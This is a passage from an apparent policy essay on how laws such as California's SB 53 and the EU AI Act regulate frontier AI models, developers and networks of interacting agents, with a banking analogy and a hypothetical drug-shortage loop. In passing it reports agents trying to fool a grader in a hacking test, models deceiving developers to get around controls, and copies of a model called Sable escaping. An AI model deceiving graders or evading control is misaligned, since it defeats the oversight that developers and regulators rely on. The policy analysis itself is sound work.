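California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and it places its heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. SB 53 therefore covers unreleased models more clearly than the AI Act does.

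Its definition of catastrophe is narrower, covering only harm from a single incident in which a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A slow loss of influence to AI, as in Kulveit's scenario, would not count.

Companies must also report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, which the July attack did not. They must report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents tried to fool a grader in a test of hacking, so lawyers could argue either way about whether this rule applies. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, take the attack as evidence that the United States needs better requirements for sharing information.

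Other American rules also target developers, including the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 and an Illinois law that regulates the development of a model as well as its release. In a separate report on loss of control, Pistillo (2025) notes that SB 53, the EU code and a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal all require developers to assess and reduce that risk.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The draft SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators at the companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against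 third parties, which would have given Hugging Face an obvious party to sue.

### Why regulate the company?

The July incident is a good reason to look beyond the model. No evaluation of the model would have revealed that OpenAI was running the test without its usual monitors, or that its staff would misread the early warnings. A company also has one set of managers however many models it trains, and it can do damage with a model long before releasing it.

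In 2025 Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed such "entity-based" regulation, triggered, for instance, by a company's spending on AI research. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 likewise assessed whole companies rather than individual models. This approach helped in METR's later study of Anthropic, where METR found an acceleration that was clear only when it included unreleased models.

Compliance with company-level rules is hard to check. An inspector can count training operations, but would find it much harder to measure whether staff take a strange alert seriously, and a company that knows an inspection is coming can write documents that make its practices look better than they are. These rules also do little about a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer no longer controls how people run it.

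Even a very well-run developer sees only part of what happens when its customers' agents meet agents from elsewhere.

### Networks, and what banking supervisors learned

Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, has written two reports on this problem with support from the Australian government. In the earlier one, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues assumed that one organisation controlled all the agents. They found that groups of agents could still fail in ways that individual agents would not, for example by reinforcing each other's mistakes.

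In their August 2026 report, Reid and colleagues examine agents that act across organisational boundaries and identify who is in a position to act on each risk. On the open internet, firms depend on public infrastructure, such as reliable identities for agents, that no single firm can supply. Investigators may have to reconstruct a chain of events from several firms' logs before they can tell whose agent caused a failure. Punishing the agent is pointless, so some person or company has to be accountable for what it does. The report makes no policy recommendations, but legislators can use it to identify gaps that neither companies nor voluntary agreements are likely to fill.

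International guidance has begun to move in the same direction. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes "Multi-Agent Stability" among ten principles for managing agents, and lists it under testing and deployment, alongside resistance to attack.

Banking supervisors made a comparable change after the 2008 financial crisis. Before then, they mostly asked whether each bank could survive its own losses. Suppose a bank owns bonds worth 100 and owes 94, so it has 6 in capital. If bond prices fall by 3 per cent, it has 3 in capital left, and it sells half its bonds to be safe. The sales push prices down by another 1 per cent, which costs the bank less than 1, so it survives.

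Suppose ten such banks do this at once and push prices down by 10 per cent. Each bank loses 4.85 on the bonds it has kept, which is more than its remaining capital, so all ten fail. A supervisor who tested them one at a time would have passed them all. This can happen even if the banks have lent each other nothing and none has made a bad decision. Anthropic's agents at the job queue similarly caused a failure by all reacting sensibly in the same way.

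After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators demanded more capital from banks whose collapse would damage others, and set up bodies to watch the financial system as a whole. The Bank of England later ran an exercise in which about 50 banks, insurers, funds and clearing houses described how they would respond to the same shock. The Bank then told them how the market would react to their combined responses and asked again. Some funds turned out to be counting on loans that banks did not intend to make.

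An AI regulator could run a similar exercise with companies' agents, and do it more cheaply, because it can copy an agent but not a bank's trading floor. Banking supervisors, though, start with a list of licensed banks and a legal right to see their accounts. Nobody has a list of the agents that deal with one another on the internet, and many exist for only a few minutes. The exercise would be much easier to start in a sector such as banking or electricity, where a regulator already knows the firms.

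### A shortage caused by three firms

Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent orders 100 doses of a drug a week. After a short delay on the road, a carrier's scheduling agent quotes two weeks for delivery instead of one. The hospital's agent doubles its order to 200 to cover the wait. A distributor's sales agent books twice as much transport, so the carrier's agent quotes four weeks, and the hospital's agent orders 400. After one more round, the order is for 800 doses, the distributor's entire stock. A second hospital gets none, and a patient there dies.

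Suppose the hospital and the distributor use large models from two different developers, and the carrier uses a small model below the AI Act's threshold.

| Unit the rule watches | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | a large model that misreads delivery dates | two large models that behave sensibly in every test, and the carrier's small one |
| Developer | a developer that ignored earlier reports of runaway orders | the three firms, which develop no AI |
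| Deployed system | a purchasing agent with no limit on its orders | many orders that are each within a firm's limit but exhaust the stock together |
| Network | the loop itself, if someone can see all three firms' records | the same loop between firms that share no platform or regulator |

The easiest remedy is an order limit at the hospital. If the agent had needed a person's approval for orders above 200 doses, the loop would have stopped after one round. But the hospital has little reason to impose a limit to benefit patients elsewhere, so a rule on deployed systems would probably have to require one.

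The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly, so the death would count, and either developer might have to investigate. Each would find that its model acted as a competent buyer or seller would have, and neither would have the other two firms' records. SB 53 would not treat a single death as a catastrophe.

### The case for starting with the model

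Rules on models have lasted despite these objections so far because regulators can apply them. A developer knows roughly how much computing power a training run will use before it begins, so it can tell in advance whether the law applies, and a regulator can check the figure. The threshold is crude, and the Act's drafters knew it. The recital behind it, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and for additional tests of capability.

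A model also has a provider with an address, staff and money, which a network lacks. If a duty falls on everyone in a network, in practice nobody may carry it out. A provider can often fix a flaw for all its customers at once, which thousands of hospitals and carriers could not do by adjusting their own software. For example, a newer version of Claude fixed the flaw in most of Shen and colleagues' settings.

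These are good reasons to start with the model, but not to test it only in isolation. The existing code already mentions collusion and the software around a model, so the Commission could use it to ask developers to test groups of copies. Firms that connect agents could keep compatible records and name someone who can disconnect the agents. Tomašev and colleagues want similar safeguards for their agent market, but a legislature could also require them of firms that would never join such a market.

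### The answers built into the rules

The AI Act and its code treat any dangerous goal as a property of the model. Their strongest remedy is therefore to recall the model, which would work well against Sable if it happened before any copy escaped. A recall would do little about the production web, because a company could switch to another model and carry on.

A threshold for one training run is based on the assumption that dangerous capability is concentrated in a single model. That was reasonable when legislators wrote the Act, and it still holds for the most capable systems. But the threshold doesn't account for the number of copies, even though OpenAI's agents achieved much more as a group than one of them probably could have.

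The law counts AI systems by model, whether or not they act together. A thousand copies of one model count as one even when they work against each other, and three cooperating models from different developers count as three. A model can also pose a systemic risk without being misaligned, for example by obediently helping a criminal.

The AI Office depends heavily on reports from providers, who are usually the first to notice a problem. The Office now has considerable power to demand access to a model, but it would not have learned from that access that the hospital's agent had just ordered the last 800 doses.
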